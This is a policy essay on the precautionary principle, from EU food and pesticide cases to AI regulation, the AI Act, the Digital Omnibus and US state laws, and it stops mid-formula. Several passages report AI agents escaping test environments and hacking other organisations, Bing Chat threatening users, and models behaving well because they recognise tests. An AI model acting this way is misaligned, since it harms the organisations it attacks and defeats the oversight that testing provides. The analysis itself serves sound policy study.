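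Garnett and Parsons graded three of the eight laws as strong (including the main directive on releasing genetically modified organisms), three as moderate and two as weak. They graded five of the seven decisions and judgments as weak. Courts and officials had usually demanded credible evidence before accepting a restriction, as when the Court of Justice rejected a Dutch ban on breakfast cereals with added vitamins. The exception was the export ban on British beef, which the court upheld on thinner evidence because the possible harm was so serious.

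Some of the grades are doubtful. Garnett and Parsons grade the law on food flavourings as weak, although certain flavourings have to pass a risk assessment before they can be sold, which is how a strong version of the principle works. They also list a 2008 Council decision on chemical washes for poultry as the rejection of a ban, but the Council rejected a Commission proposal to allow the washes, and so kept them out of European slaughterhouses. That decision belongs nearer the strong end of the scale. Syngenta, which was then fighting the neonicotinoid restrictions in court, supported the research, though Garnett and Parsons state that the views are their own.

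The pattern in the judgments may also have a simpler explanation than a consistent standard of evidence. EU judges seem to ask more of a national government that departs from common rules than of the institution that writes them. In each of the Danish, Dutch and German cases, one country wanted stricter rules than its neighbours, which threatened free trade within the EU. In the beef case, the Commission had imposed the restriction. The later neonicotinoid judgments fit this explanation, since the courts again deferred to the Commission.

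According to Garnett and Parsons, *The Reality of Precaution*, a book by Jonathan Wiener and colleagues, compared how the EU and the United States regulated 100 risks and found that neither was consistently more cautious. The political scientist David Vogel, by contrast, found that Europe had generally become more precautionary and the United States less so. The choice of cases helps reconcile these findings. Vogel studied selected controversies, while Wiener's team drew its 100 risks at random from a list of nearly 3,000, most of which never made the news.

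Sunstein's examples, like Wiener's, show Europe being stricter about some dangers and the United States about others. Europe was stricter about hormones in beef, but the United States was stricter about BSE in blood donations, and its workplace safety rules were tougher than Sweden's in the 1960s and 1970s. We would expect this pattern if a country's caution depends on which dangers have frightened its voters and which industries have good lobbyists. It is evidence against the idea that Europe owes its stricter rules to a principle in its treaty. It does not show that either side chose its priorities badly, since a country with a recent BSE epidemic has good reason to worry more about BSE.

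### The innovation principle

Lost innovation is probably the hardest harm from a false alarm to measure, because nobody can examine a product that no one invented. Industry's response is the innovation principle, which OECD's *The PP and innovation* traces to a 2013 open letter. In the letter, the European Risk Forum called innovation "a driver for jobs and growth" and asked the presidents of the three main EU institutions to have officials assess and address the effect on innovation whenever they consider a new policy or rule.

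Unlike the precautionary principle, the innovation principle does not appear in the EU treaties, but the Commission included it in its Better Regulation toolbox, a guide for officials who draft and evaluate laws. According to the European Law Blog, applying it can mean supervised test sites, clauses that permit experiments, or agreements in which regulators help innovators overcome a legal obstacle.

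The Commission at first maintained that the innovation principle and the precautionary principle complement each other. Its in-house think tank, the European Political Strategy Centre, argued that precaution helps innovators by giving them a procedure for dealing with risks that nobody can yet rule out. The legal scholars Garnett, Van Calster and Reins think that a qualified innovation principle, one that recognises a duty to act responsibly, would be compatible with precaution. Critics see the innovation principle as a tool of corporate power that competes with precaution and leads to deregulation. Others call it unnecessary because EU law already requires officials to balance economic and environmental aims.

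Who is right depends on what officials must do with their findings. If they only have to estimate and consider the effect on innovation, the innovation principle adds little to the 2000 guidelines, under which officials should already examine the costs of acting and of not acting. If they must also avoid rules that slow innovation, the principle creates a presumption against restriction, which weakens precaution. The 2013 letter fits the second reading better, because it says officials should "address" the effect as well as assess it, and it mentions no harm that an innovation might do.

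Defenders of precaution reply that restrictions can stimulate innovation. Hansen and Tickner say that the popularity of saccharin had discouraged companies from developing other, more expensive sweeteners, and that all four of the false alarms they identified led to new research. Four cases are little evidence, and the argument doesn't consider what the same scientists would otherwise have worked on. A restriction clearly changes the direction of research, but it may not increase the total amount. The effect probably differs between a product with several possible replacements and one with none.

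The European Environment Agency makes a better argument, reported by the OECD, for acting on weaker evidence than scientists require to establish a cause. It says that companies now modify some technologies so quickly that, by the time researchers have clear evidence of harm, the version they studied is no longer on sale and the producer can say that the new one is safe. If so, a regulator who waits for strong evidence will always be judging an old product. Acting on weaker evidence makes sense for limited and reversible measures, but it also causes more false alarms, so regulators should review such measures early.

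The OECD illustrates the dilemma with the steam engine. A regulator in 1800 with knowledge of modern climate science might have refused to approve it, which would have prevented global warming but also most of the growth in living standards since. Instead of simply approving or rejecting a technology, the OECD recommends running small trials, approving it with periodic reviews, and changing the rules as results come in. Small trials would have revealed that boilers could explode, but not that steam engines would change the climate, because that took millions of engines running for more than a century. Regulators would have had to rely almost entirely on the periodic reviews to detect harms of that kind.

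According to the European Law Blog, the Commission arguably applied the innovation principle when it drafted Omnibus X. If it did, it skipped the impact assessment that the principle is supposed to require. A company that can sell an old pesticide indefinitely, without paying to renew its approval every 15 years, has less reason to look for a safer replacement, however it spends the savings.

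## Arguments over applying the principle to AI

The gravest harm people fear from AI is that humans will lose control of systems more capable than themselves, with extinction as the worst outcome. This has never happened, and experts disagree about whether it can, whereas inspectors could measure the dust in an asbestos factory and vets could count the cattle with BSE. Supporters of precaution see the uncertainty about AI as a reason to restrict it early, while opponents see it as a reason to wait.

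### The case for precaution

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) distinguishes two problems. The alignment problem is to make an AI system pursue what people intended, and the control problem is to be able to stop or correct the system if it does not. People can repair a misaligned system as long as they control it, but they may not get the chance if they lose control as well. A capable system might resist being switched off or copy itself across the internet, and shutting it down could be ruinous if power grids and banks depended on it. The harm would then be irreversible, which is when the economic case for restricting first is strongest.

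Experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. In a 2022 survey of researchers who work on language-processing AI, over a third agreed that AI could cause one this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Although disagreement does not prove that a danger is real, the WTO's Appellate Body let governments rely on a minority view if it came from qualified and respected scientists, and many of those who warn about AI meet that description.

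AI also changes faster than the assessments of it. Ninety-six experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published the *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025. Bengio warned in the introduction that new risks had emerged since the interim version of May 2024 (Gulotta, *The European Normative Response to the Data Society*, 2026).

The case for applying the principle to AI rested largely on thought experiments until recently. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI software. Anthropic and Meta reported that their models had also hacked other organisations during testing, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. In September Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI at more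 than 10 per cent, and the heads of several AI companies called for slower development.

More than 20 political leaders signed a *Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on 21 September. They want mandatory testing before deployment, independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks, and possibly an international institution that convenes governments when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds. The call is not binding and does not define those thresholds (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026).

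The July incidents are good evidence that AI agents can break out of a weak test environment and do real damage. They are much weaker evidence of a risk of extinction, because extinction would require a system to keep control while people and governments tried to take it back. Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement, and there is no record of past cases to check it against.

### From scientific uncertainty to a legal duty

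Druzin and colleagues argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI's catastrophic risks. They first have to show that the precautionary principle applies to AI, and they cite treaties on the climate, the sea, biodiversity and chemicals, the WTO agreement on food safety, and a 2024 opinion in which the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea told states to apply precaution to greenhouse gases that harm the oceans. However, these texts concern the environment, food and health. Druzin and colleagues note in their footnotes that a WTO panel in 2006 knew of no international court that had recognised precaution as a general principle of law, and that the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst confined it to the environment. Extending the principle to AI is a reasonable analogy but not settled law.

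Another difficulty is that the Rio Declaration removes an excuse for inaction but does not create a duty to act. To establish such a duty, Druzin and colleagues rely on due diligence, the obligation of states to take reasonable care that activities under their control do not cause harm. In 2011 a chamber of the same tribunal held that this obligation applies even when the evidence is insufficient, if there are "plausible indications of potential risks". That opinion concerned states that sponsor deep-sea mining and had accepted obligations under a treaty on the seabed.

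The right to life is a broader basis because nearly all states recognise it. The United Nations Human Rights Committee wrote in 2019 that states must respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life, and it has since considered a complaint about sea-level rise 10 to 15 years ahead. The European Court of Human Rights has required states to supervise dangerous activities such as a waste site or a reservoir near people's homes. However, engineers know how a reservoir floods a town and are uncertain about whether and when it will, but there is dispute over how AI would cause harm. The committee's explicit endorsement of precaution also came in a passage about environmental threats.

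These authorities support a modest duty fairly well. A state where companies build the most capable AI systems should investigate the danger, supervise the companies, inform the public and exchange information with other states. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against Romania in 2009 partly because the state had failed to assess an industrial risk seriously and tell people about it. A duty to investigate is a small burden and makes sense before anyone has proved the danger.

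Druzin and colleagues argue that states should keep AI products off the market until developers fully understand their possible harms. Nobody fully understands the possible harms of any widely used technology, so this standard would amount to a permanent ban. Druzin and colleagues also argue that the burden of proof should fall on developers because developers have the information. That is a good reason to make developers disclose it. But the International Court of Justice held in 2010 that a precautionary approach does not in itself reverse the burden of proof, and they concede that the reversal lacks sufficient international support.

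Their starting point, that the risk of extinction is "non-zero", is also too weak. The EU courts disregard purely hypothetical risks, as Gulotta notes. If the possible damage is treated as unlimited, any probability above zero justifies a ban, and no new evidence can end it. Such a ban could not meet the Commission's condition that precautionary measures be open to review. "Plausible indications" is a better threshold, and AI has come closer to meeting it since July 2026.

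Even a sound legal duty would be hard to enforce. Human rights law directly binds states but not companies. The leading AI companies are in the United States, which does not let individuals complain to the Human Rights Committee, and China, which has not ratified the treaty that the committee oversees.

Gulotta makes a more limited proposal for EU law. In July 2025 the European Commission referred to the precautionary principle in connection with AI for the first time, in guidelines on what counts as significant harm from manipulative systems. Gulotta wants regulators to apply it more widely, for example to stop tools that make realistic fake videos on platforms open to minors, because nobody yet knows the psychological effect on children bullied with such videos. This use of the principle fits the EU model better than a general duty to prevent extinction, because the group at risk is clear,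 researchers can study the harm, and regulators could lift the restriction if it proved unnecessary.

### A ban and the conditions for lifting it

The best-known strong version of precaution for AI is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on technological risks, published in October 2025. Its signatories, who include Bengio and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, call for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially every cognitive task. The ban would stay until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so.

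A March 2023 open letter from the same institute had asked for a six-month pause, which did not happen. The 2025 statement instead ties the length of the ban to knowledge and public consent, much as the Commission's 2000 guidelines do for precautionary measures. It also improves on the EU's hormone directive by at least naming conditions for lifting the ban.

These conditions set no measurable standard. *Top scholars call for evidence based approach to AI policy*, a summary by Stanford's AI research institute, HAI, predicts that consensus will be difficult because the field is so divided on core issues. If lifting a ban requires broad consensus, a fairly small minority may be able to keep it in place permanently. Supporters could reply that the default should favour the ban when a mistake might be irreversible. They would still need to say which experiments or proofs should change a reasonable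 sceptic's mind.

The statement does not settle who should produce that evidence either. A ban removes developers' chance to profit, but they would still have a motive to fund safety research if they believed good results could end the ban. Researchers could also learn much from existing, weaker systems, but it is unclear how far those findings would apply to a superintelligent system, which nobody could lawfully build to check. The biologists who paused recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 faced a milder form of this problem.

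The European Commission's chief scientific advisers and its ethics group take a more graduated approach. Their joint statement of 16 November 2026, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, recommends that lower-risk uses of AI move faster, while "high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult-to-reverse deployments" undergo stronger testing and have effective safeguards and human oversight. It also calls for Europe to be able to evaluate AI systems independently of the companies that make them.

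Reversibility is a sensible dividing line. A company can withdraw a chatbot from its own servers within hours, but nobody can recall a model after its developer has published the weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. However, any rule that begins at deployment would miss harm like that in the July incidents, when systems did damage while companies were still testing them. The advisers do also treat safety as a prerequisite for development.

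A fixed testing period would fill part of that gap. According to the Russian news site Nakanune.ru, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed independent audits and a pause of 60 to 90 days after each new model is trained. Such a pause has quasi-option value only if testers can learn something important in that time and someone has the power to stop the release. EU ministers responded to Amodei's warnings on 1 December by calling for a global agreement on AI safety, according to UA.News (*EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*).

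### The case against

Opponents say the feared mechanisms are speculative. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, complained that a California safety bill would force developers to write "speculative fiction" about machines running amok. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their book *AI Snake Oil* that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of a catastrophe from human-level AI because there are no past cases to calibrate the estimate against.

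A probability estimate such as 10 per cent looks more exact than it is. But precaution is meant for situations without reliable probabilities, so the lack of a reliable figure cannot rule it out. Without one, it is hard to determine how strict a restriction is justified, which is a stronger objection to an indefinite ban than to mandatory testing.

A second group of critics argues that precaution would sacrifice certain benefits to avoid uncertain harms. The legal scholar John McGinnis, whom Druzin and colleagues quote, sees "an overwhelming case" against regulating AI for existential risk now, because doing so would delay extraordinary benefits. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin, writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, warn that precaution would slow economic growth and social progress. These losses could be large, since people die of diseases that better science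 might cure, but their size depends on the restriction. A ban on superintelligence would leave today's AI tools in use, whereas requiring developers to fully understand every model would not.

McGinnis would delay regulation, rather than the technology, until regulators know more. This can be the right choice, because early rules may target the wrong danger and be hard to repeal. Waiting works if the harm appears gradually and people can reverse it, as with a hiring program that discriminates, but not if the first clear evidence is the catastrophe itself, which is the case that worries supporters of precaution. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether there will be a warning in time.

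Another objection is that a country that restricts its own companies may lose ground to rivals that do not, while the danger remains. The United States and China, the leading AI powers, did not sign the September call. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that President Trump told the United Nations the following day that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

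This is a strong argument against one country acting alone on a danger that crosses borders, but a poor one against an agreement that other countries can verify, and the September call includes a demand for verification. The North Sea states faced a smaller version of the problem and dealt with it by promising cuts together. The objection also holds only if it matters who builds the most capable system, which is plausible for weapons or economic power but less so for a system that nobody can control.

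Some critics want different rules instead of none. *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that regulators designed precautionary risk management for an older kind of AI, which draws conclusions from large data sets, and that those methods are unsuitable for generative models such as ChatGPT. It favors case-based rules for specific applications.

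For many harms, it seems right to regulate the applications of AI rather than the underlying models. A regulator can define an acceptable error in a medical device or a credit decision, but can hardly do so for a model that might be used for anything. But application rules don't cover dangers that arise before a model is applied. The agents that escaped in July were still in testing, so no rule for hospitals or banks would have covered them. A government can combine application rules with some duties on the developer of the underlying model, and if it chooses only application rules, it leaves out the systems that frighten people most.

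### How much evidence to demand

The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early, on limited evidence, may adopt measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary, while those that wait for stronger evidence may be unprepared or too late to prevent harm. These familiar risks of false alarms and missed dangers are harder to manage with AI because its capabilities can increase sharply between assessments.

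In 2024, seventeen researchers, with Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University as first author, called for "evidence-based AI policy". They wrote that governments should require strong evidence of a risk before adopting policies that commit them heavily. Others went further, including the investor Martin Casado, who wanted no new regulation until people understood the marginal risk of AI, meaning the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems.

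Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that too high a standard of evidence makes the missing evidence harder to collect. If regulators must prove a danger before they can require disclosure, and the proof is in the companies' files, regulators may never see it. The paper cites Bing Chat, an assistant Microsoft announced in February 2023 that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause.

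Casper and colleagues also think that the existing evidence is biased towards harms that are easy to measure or have happened before. They point out that the space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth, and that this record helped engineers to discount the warnings. The record proved little, because even a shuttle with a 28 per cent chance of disaster on each flight would complete nine in a row about 5 per cent of the time (0.72⁹ ≈ 0.05).

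In their most pointed argument, Casper and colleagues note that tobacco and fossil-fuel interests demanded more research to delay regulation, and they print old quotations beside recent ones about AI to show how similar they sound. They add that five of the 17 researchers had industry ties that the 2024 article did not disclose. The ties should have been disclosed, but the comparison proves less than it seems to. An honest sceptic would use the same words as a dishonest one. Tobacco and climate change are also cases in which the warnings turned out to be right, and a collection of past false alarms would favour the sceptics.

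Casper and colleagues' practical proposals are fairly moderate. They separate process rules, which make companies assess, document and report risks, from substantive limits on what companies may build. They list 15 goals for obtaining better evidence, and find that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States could all do more to meet them. A reporting duty that proves unnecessary creates some extra paperwork, so justifying one takes much less evidence than justifying a ban.

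Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) take nearly the same position in a later *Science* article, *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*. They still want evidence to guide policy, but they also want policy to speed up the production of evidence. When experts disagree, they think governments should look for ways to do this. Narayanan, a leading sceptic of catastrophe estimates, is one of the 20 authors, so he supports rules that would make such estimates less speculative.

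The remaining disagreement is about what governments should do in the meantime. Rules that generate evidence do not protect anyone from harm that occurs before the results arrive, and neither side has a full answer to that problem. One partial solution is to decide in advance which findings will lead to which restrictions. The 2024 article proposed a similar blueprint of policy responses for different conditions. Casper and colleagues found its milestones "unworkably vague", and they were right that a blueprint needs specific thresholds to be usable.

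### How AI differs from a pesticide

Pesticide law also relies on companies for evidence, but it requires them to submit a dossier, and outsiders can check the results. The French researchers who fitted bees with radio tags, for example, needed only the insecticide and some hives. Outside researchers can query a released AI model freely, but they usually cannot inspect its training data or the company's unreleased versions. Vargas and De Gregorio (2026), in *The Transformation of European Risk Regulation*, describe how EU digital law leaves much of the risk assessment to the companies, which both create some of the risk and work with the regulator to reduce it.

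Another argument is that digital harms such as bias and misinformation depend too much on context for the empirical tests used on food and chemicals, so EU law judges them by their effect on fundamental rights. The contrast is real but easy to exaggerate. Tests for chemicals can also be disputed, as when regulators failed for nearly five years to agree on field tests for bees, and some digital harms can be measured, such as how often a hiring program rejects women. Measurement cannot settle how much unfairness to accept, but the Commission had already treated the acceptable level of risk as a political question in 2000.

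The pace of change is a greater obstacle. Renewing a pesticide approval is supposed to take up to three years, and the substance does not change in that time. AI developers release new models within months, so a review that long would end when the model it examined was obsolete. To deal with this, regulators could presume that a danger found in one model is present in its successor until the developer shows otherwise. They should not presume that a model is safe because its predecessor was, since a more capable model may do harm that its predecessor could not.

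Tests of advanced AI models are also harder to interpret than toxicology studies, because the models, unlike laboratory rats, sometimes recognise that they are being tested. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, good results are weak evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use.

If dangerous models can recognise a test, waiting for it may no longer be worthwhile. In the earlier worked example, waiting was worthwhile only if the test detected more than about 78 per cent of harmful technologies. Suppose a test detects 90 per cent of the dangerous models that do not recognise it and none of those that do. If a share *s* of dangerous models recognise the test, it detects 0.9(1 − *s*) of them, which falls below 78 per cent when *s* exceeds about 13 per cent. The real loss of detection may be smaller, because models that recognise a test may not behave well every time.

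Unreliable tests make it less useful to wait for results, but they do not automatically favour a ban. The choice then depends more on the initial estimate of the danger and on how bad each kind of error would be.

Bad test results are more informative than good ones. A model that breaks into another company's computers has shown that it can, whether or not it treated the situation as real, while a model that passes may be safe or may have recognised the test. The EU General Court took a similar view of uncontrolled field monitoring in the neonicotinoid case. The comparison is limited because a model may also misbehave in an artificial test that it treats as a game, which would be a false alarm. Evaluators can check for both errors by comparing test results with records of the same model's behaviour in real use, but AI companies hold most of those records.

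## How AI laws are updated when evidence changes

A legislature usually takes longer to amend a law than an AI developer takes to release a new model. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, deals with this by letting the European Commission change some of the Act's lists and figures without new legislation. California and New York have laws that cover only the developers of the most advanced models. Both states wrote their central definition into the statute. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of its models released that year had needed less computation than the definition requires.

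### What the Commission can change without a new law

The AI Act bans a few practices and puts heavier duties on "high-risk" systems. These are either safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices, or systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and detecting exam cheating. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, like those behind chatbots, with extra duties for models that pose a "systemic risk".

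The European Commission's main tool is the delegated act, a decision that Parliament or the Council can block. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, gives them three months to object, and either can extend that by another three. The Commission's power to adopt these acts lasts five years at a time and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes it.

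| What changes | Who acts | On what evidence | How fast | Can it loosen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses (Article 7) | Commission | 11 criteria, including reported harm | No deadline to start, then 3 to 6 months for objections | Yes, under a harder test |
| Compute threshold (Article 51) | Commission | Technical change, such as better algorithms | The same | Yes |
| Status of a single model (Articles 51 and 52) | Commission, on its own or after an alert from its scientific panel | The model's capabilities or impact | No objection period | Yes, if the provider makes its case |
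| Bans and new high-risk areas (Article 112) | Commission proposes, Parliament and Council decide | Yearly or four-yearly evaluations | As long as a new law takes | Yes |
| Code of practice (Article 56) | Its drafters revise it, the Commission assesses it | Regular monitoring | No fixed timetable | Yes, but not below the Act's own duties |

The EU's AI Act sets different risk thresholds for adding a use to its high-risk list and for removing one. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, the Commission can add a use if it falls within an area already on the list and is at least as risky as the uses there. To remove one, the Commission must find that it no longer poses any significant risk and that the change does not lower the overall level of protection. Suppose officials scored risk from 0 to 10, listed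 uses typically scored 5, and anything above 2 counted as significant. A new use that scored 3 could not be added, but a listed use that had fallen from 5 to 3 could not be removed. This keeps uses from moving on and off the list with every study, but it also gives lasting weight to what lawmakers wrote in 2024.

The Commission may add a use to the high-risk list before harm is proven. It may take account of "documented allegations" sent to national authorities, and of significant concerns that harm is likely. It must also consider whether people can override the system and how large its benefits are. Stronger evidence is needed to change the exemptions in Article 6, which free a listed system from the high-risk duties if, for instance, it only performs a narrow procedural task. The Commission may widen these exemptions and must delete one when protection requires it, but in both cases it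 needs "concrete and reliable evidence". That standard seems higher than the reasonable doubt that suffices to restrict a pesticide, so a flawed exemption could remain in force longer than the approval of a harmful insecticide.

The July amendments may have temporarily suspended these powers. Lawmakers postponed the start of the part of the Act that contains Articles 6 and 7 to December 2027, and on a literal reading the Commission cannot update the list before then. A court might well decide that the postponement applies only to companies' duties. The loss would be modest, since a newly listed use would carry no duties before that date anyway, but the Commission could have used the time for drafting and for the objection period.

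The European Commission's *Article 112* sets out the fixed reviews of the EU AI Act. Every year the Commission assesses whether the high-risk list and the bans need changing. By August 2028, and every four years after that, it considers whether the list needs new areas, and by August 2029 it reports on the Act as a whole. The compute threshold has no review date. Lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties without moving the review dates. When the August 2028 review is due, the Commission will therefore have eight months of experience with the duties for listed uses and none with those for products, which begin that same day.

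The code of practice is the most flexible of these instruments. It describes how providers of general-purpose models can meet their duties, and providers may rely on it if the Commission has judged it adequate. The July amendments removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity through a formal legal act. The Commission now monitors the code, assesses whether it covers the duties in the Act, and publishes the result. Drafters could add a new safety test within weeks of a worrying discovery, without a vote in Parliament. But the article sets no deadline for doing so, and a company that dislikes the new version can decline to sign it and show compliance another way.

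### Rights or scientific doubt

On one view, the AI Act rests more on fundamental rights than on scientific precaution, and much of the text supports this. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, a definition associated with prevention. It also treats reversibility differently from economists. When the Commission assesses a use, it must consider how easily people can correct or reverse the outcome, but under Article 7 an adverse effect on health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. If a bank's software discriminates against a customer, the harm does not count as easily reversible even if the bank corrects the decision the next morning.

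When research removes the scientific doubt behind a ban, the ban loses its basis, in line with the Communication of 2000. A ban based on a right does not depend on research in this way. For example, no study could change the fact that a person did not consent to a fake nude image. New evidence can still show that a practice exists, that it has spread, or that a safeguard against it fails. Such evidence usually leads to new or tighter rules, and seldom to the repeal of an old one.

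The rules on general-purpose models fit this view less well. If enough computation went into a model, the rules presume it is dangerous enough for extra duties before anyone has observed harm, and the provider has to rebut the presumption. Pesticide rules are precautionary in a similar way, but they also require approval before sale.

### The Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus, a regulation of July 2026, was the first formal set of amendments to the AI Act, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025. Parliament adopted amendments in March 2026 and, after a deal with the Council, its final position on 16 June, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days before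 most of the high-risk duties were due to begin. So the EU can revise this law in about eight months, at least when a deadline is approaching and industry wants the change.

New evidence had most influence on the ban on "nudification" apps, which make sexual images of real people without their consent. Parliament and the Council added the ban during the negotiations, as it was not in the Commission's proposal. The preamble cites developments since 2024, including the widespread use of such systems. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material and has applied since 2 December 2026. Unlike the scientific evidence from the bee studies, this evidence showed a change in scale, and nobody disputed the mechanism or the harm. The Commission could not have acted alone, because it has no power to add a banned practice by delegated act. Lawmakers attached the ban to a package that was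 already moving fast, and a separate bill would probably not have passed as soon.

The ban can also adapt to new evidence without being amended. A provider breaks it by selling a system intended to produce such images, or one that foreseeably and repeatably produces them and lacks reasonable safeguards. According to the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably work, and a provider must correct misuse that it observes or that others report. German law similarly tied emission limits to modern technology in 1974. The duty becomes stricter as filters improve, and a provider must respond when someone discovers a new way around a filter.

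The duties for listed high-risk uses were postponed from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The preamble gives two reasons: the technical standards and national authorities were late, and starting on time would have raised companies' costs by more than was justified. It does not suggest that anyone had found the systems less dangerous. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed starting the duties once the Commission confirmed that standards were ready, with these two dates as the latest possible start. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates, which are easier to plan for and remove any advantage in finishing the standards late.

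Missing standards were a real problem because companies had to guess what would satisfy an inspector. But that explains lenient enforcement better than a delay of every duty. A company can keep logs, document its risks and put a human in charge of decisions without waiting for a standard, and authorities could have enforced those duties first. Economic pressure probably explains much of the decision to delay every duty instead, since the stated purpose of the Omnibus was to simplify the rules and reduce burdens.

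The 16-month delay also increases the number of high-risk systems that may never have to comply. Systems that reach the market before the duties begin stay exempt until their design changes significantly, though public authorities and their suppliers must comply by August 2030. The Omnibus clarifies that one unit sold before the duties begin exempts later units of the same type and model. A hiring program launched in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years without meeting the requirements.

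Some smaller changes affect what evidence is available. More companies are now allowed to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, which should make discrimination easier to measure. The Commission can no longer impose a common template for monitoring systems after sale, and will instead publish a voluntary one by September 2027. This gives companies flexibility, but results in different formats are harder to compare, and the Commission will need comparable results to decide whether a use still belongs on the list.

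### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used in further training. A developer of such a model whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million is a "large frontier developer" and must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

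New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, it covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and whose computation cost more than $100 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended law closely follows California's. It still uses 10^26 operations in defining a frontier model, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that large developers are now identified by revenue instead of computation. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) gives the revenue threshold as $500 million, the same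 as California's, and adds that the amendments lowered the penalties and created an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

New York revised its law before it took effect, and no new finding about AI prompted the changes. In *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Andrews attributes them to pressure from the technology industry, which conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. There was also a reasonable case for matching California, because slightly different definitions in two states create legal work without improving safety. Under the revenue test, however, a well-funded start-up could spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a dangerous model and escape the heavier duties because it had not yet sold much.

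Both laws require developers to report serious incidents, and these reports are the main way new evidence would reach the states. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, while New York allows 72 hours. The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. Under SB 53, loss of control over a frontier model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It is uncertain whether AI agents that break out of a test environment and hack another company, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, would meet either condition.

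The AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly, to include serious harm to property. But it generally does not apply to testing before a system reaches the market, unless it takes place in real-world conditions. A near miss in a laboratory is the kind of warning regulators would most want, but neither approach guarantees that they hear about it.

SB 53 includes a procedure for updating its definitions. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must review recent evidence and recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and its developers. It must consider, among other things, whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify this. The department can only advise, so the legislature would have to pass any change, and a bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January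 2028. New York's 10^26 threshold is also written into the statute, so only the legislature can change it. That legislature has shown that it can act within three months when the governor and the industry both want it to.

### What a compute threshold misses

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a model is subject to extra legal duties. Legislators like it because a developer can estimate the amount before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. The threshold works as long as computation and capability rise together.

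Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 operations, many of them considerably less. Some of these models had advanced the frontier of what AI can do. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reported that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, added that people often overestimate how much computation its models need. A LessWrong user, backslashN (2026), wrote in *backslashN's Shortform* that the total includes the later stages of training. SB 53 also counts those stages, so a different way of counting would not bring the models back under the law.

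Anthropic probably remains covered, because a company needs only one model above the 10^26 threshold to be a frontier developer. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that the Mythos and Fable models exceed it and that several of the Opus models do not. If he is right, Anthropic must still publish its framework, but SB 53's requirements for pre-release reports and incident reports would not apply to Claude models below the threshold, however capable they are. A company whose models all stayed below the threshold would have no duties under either state's law.

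The gap will widen if training keeps becoming more efficient. Suppose that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor *g* each year. A model as capable as one that took 10^26 operations at the start then needs

10^26 / *g*^*t*

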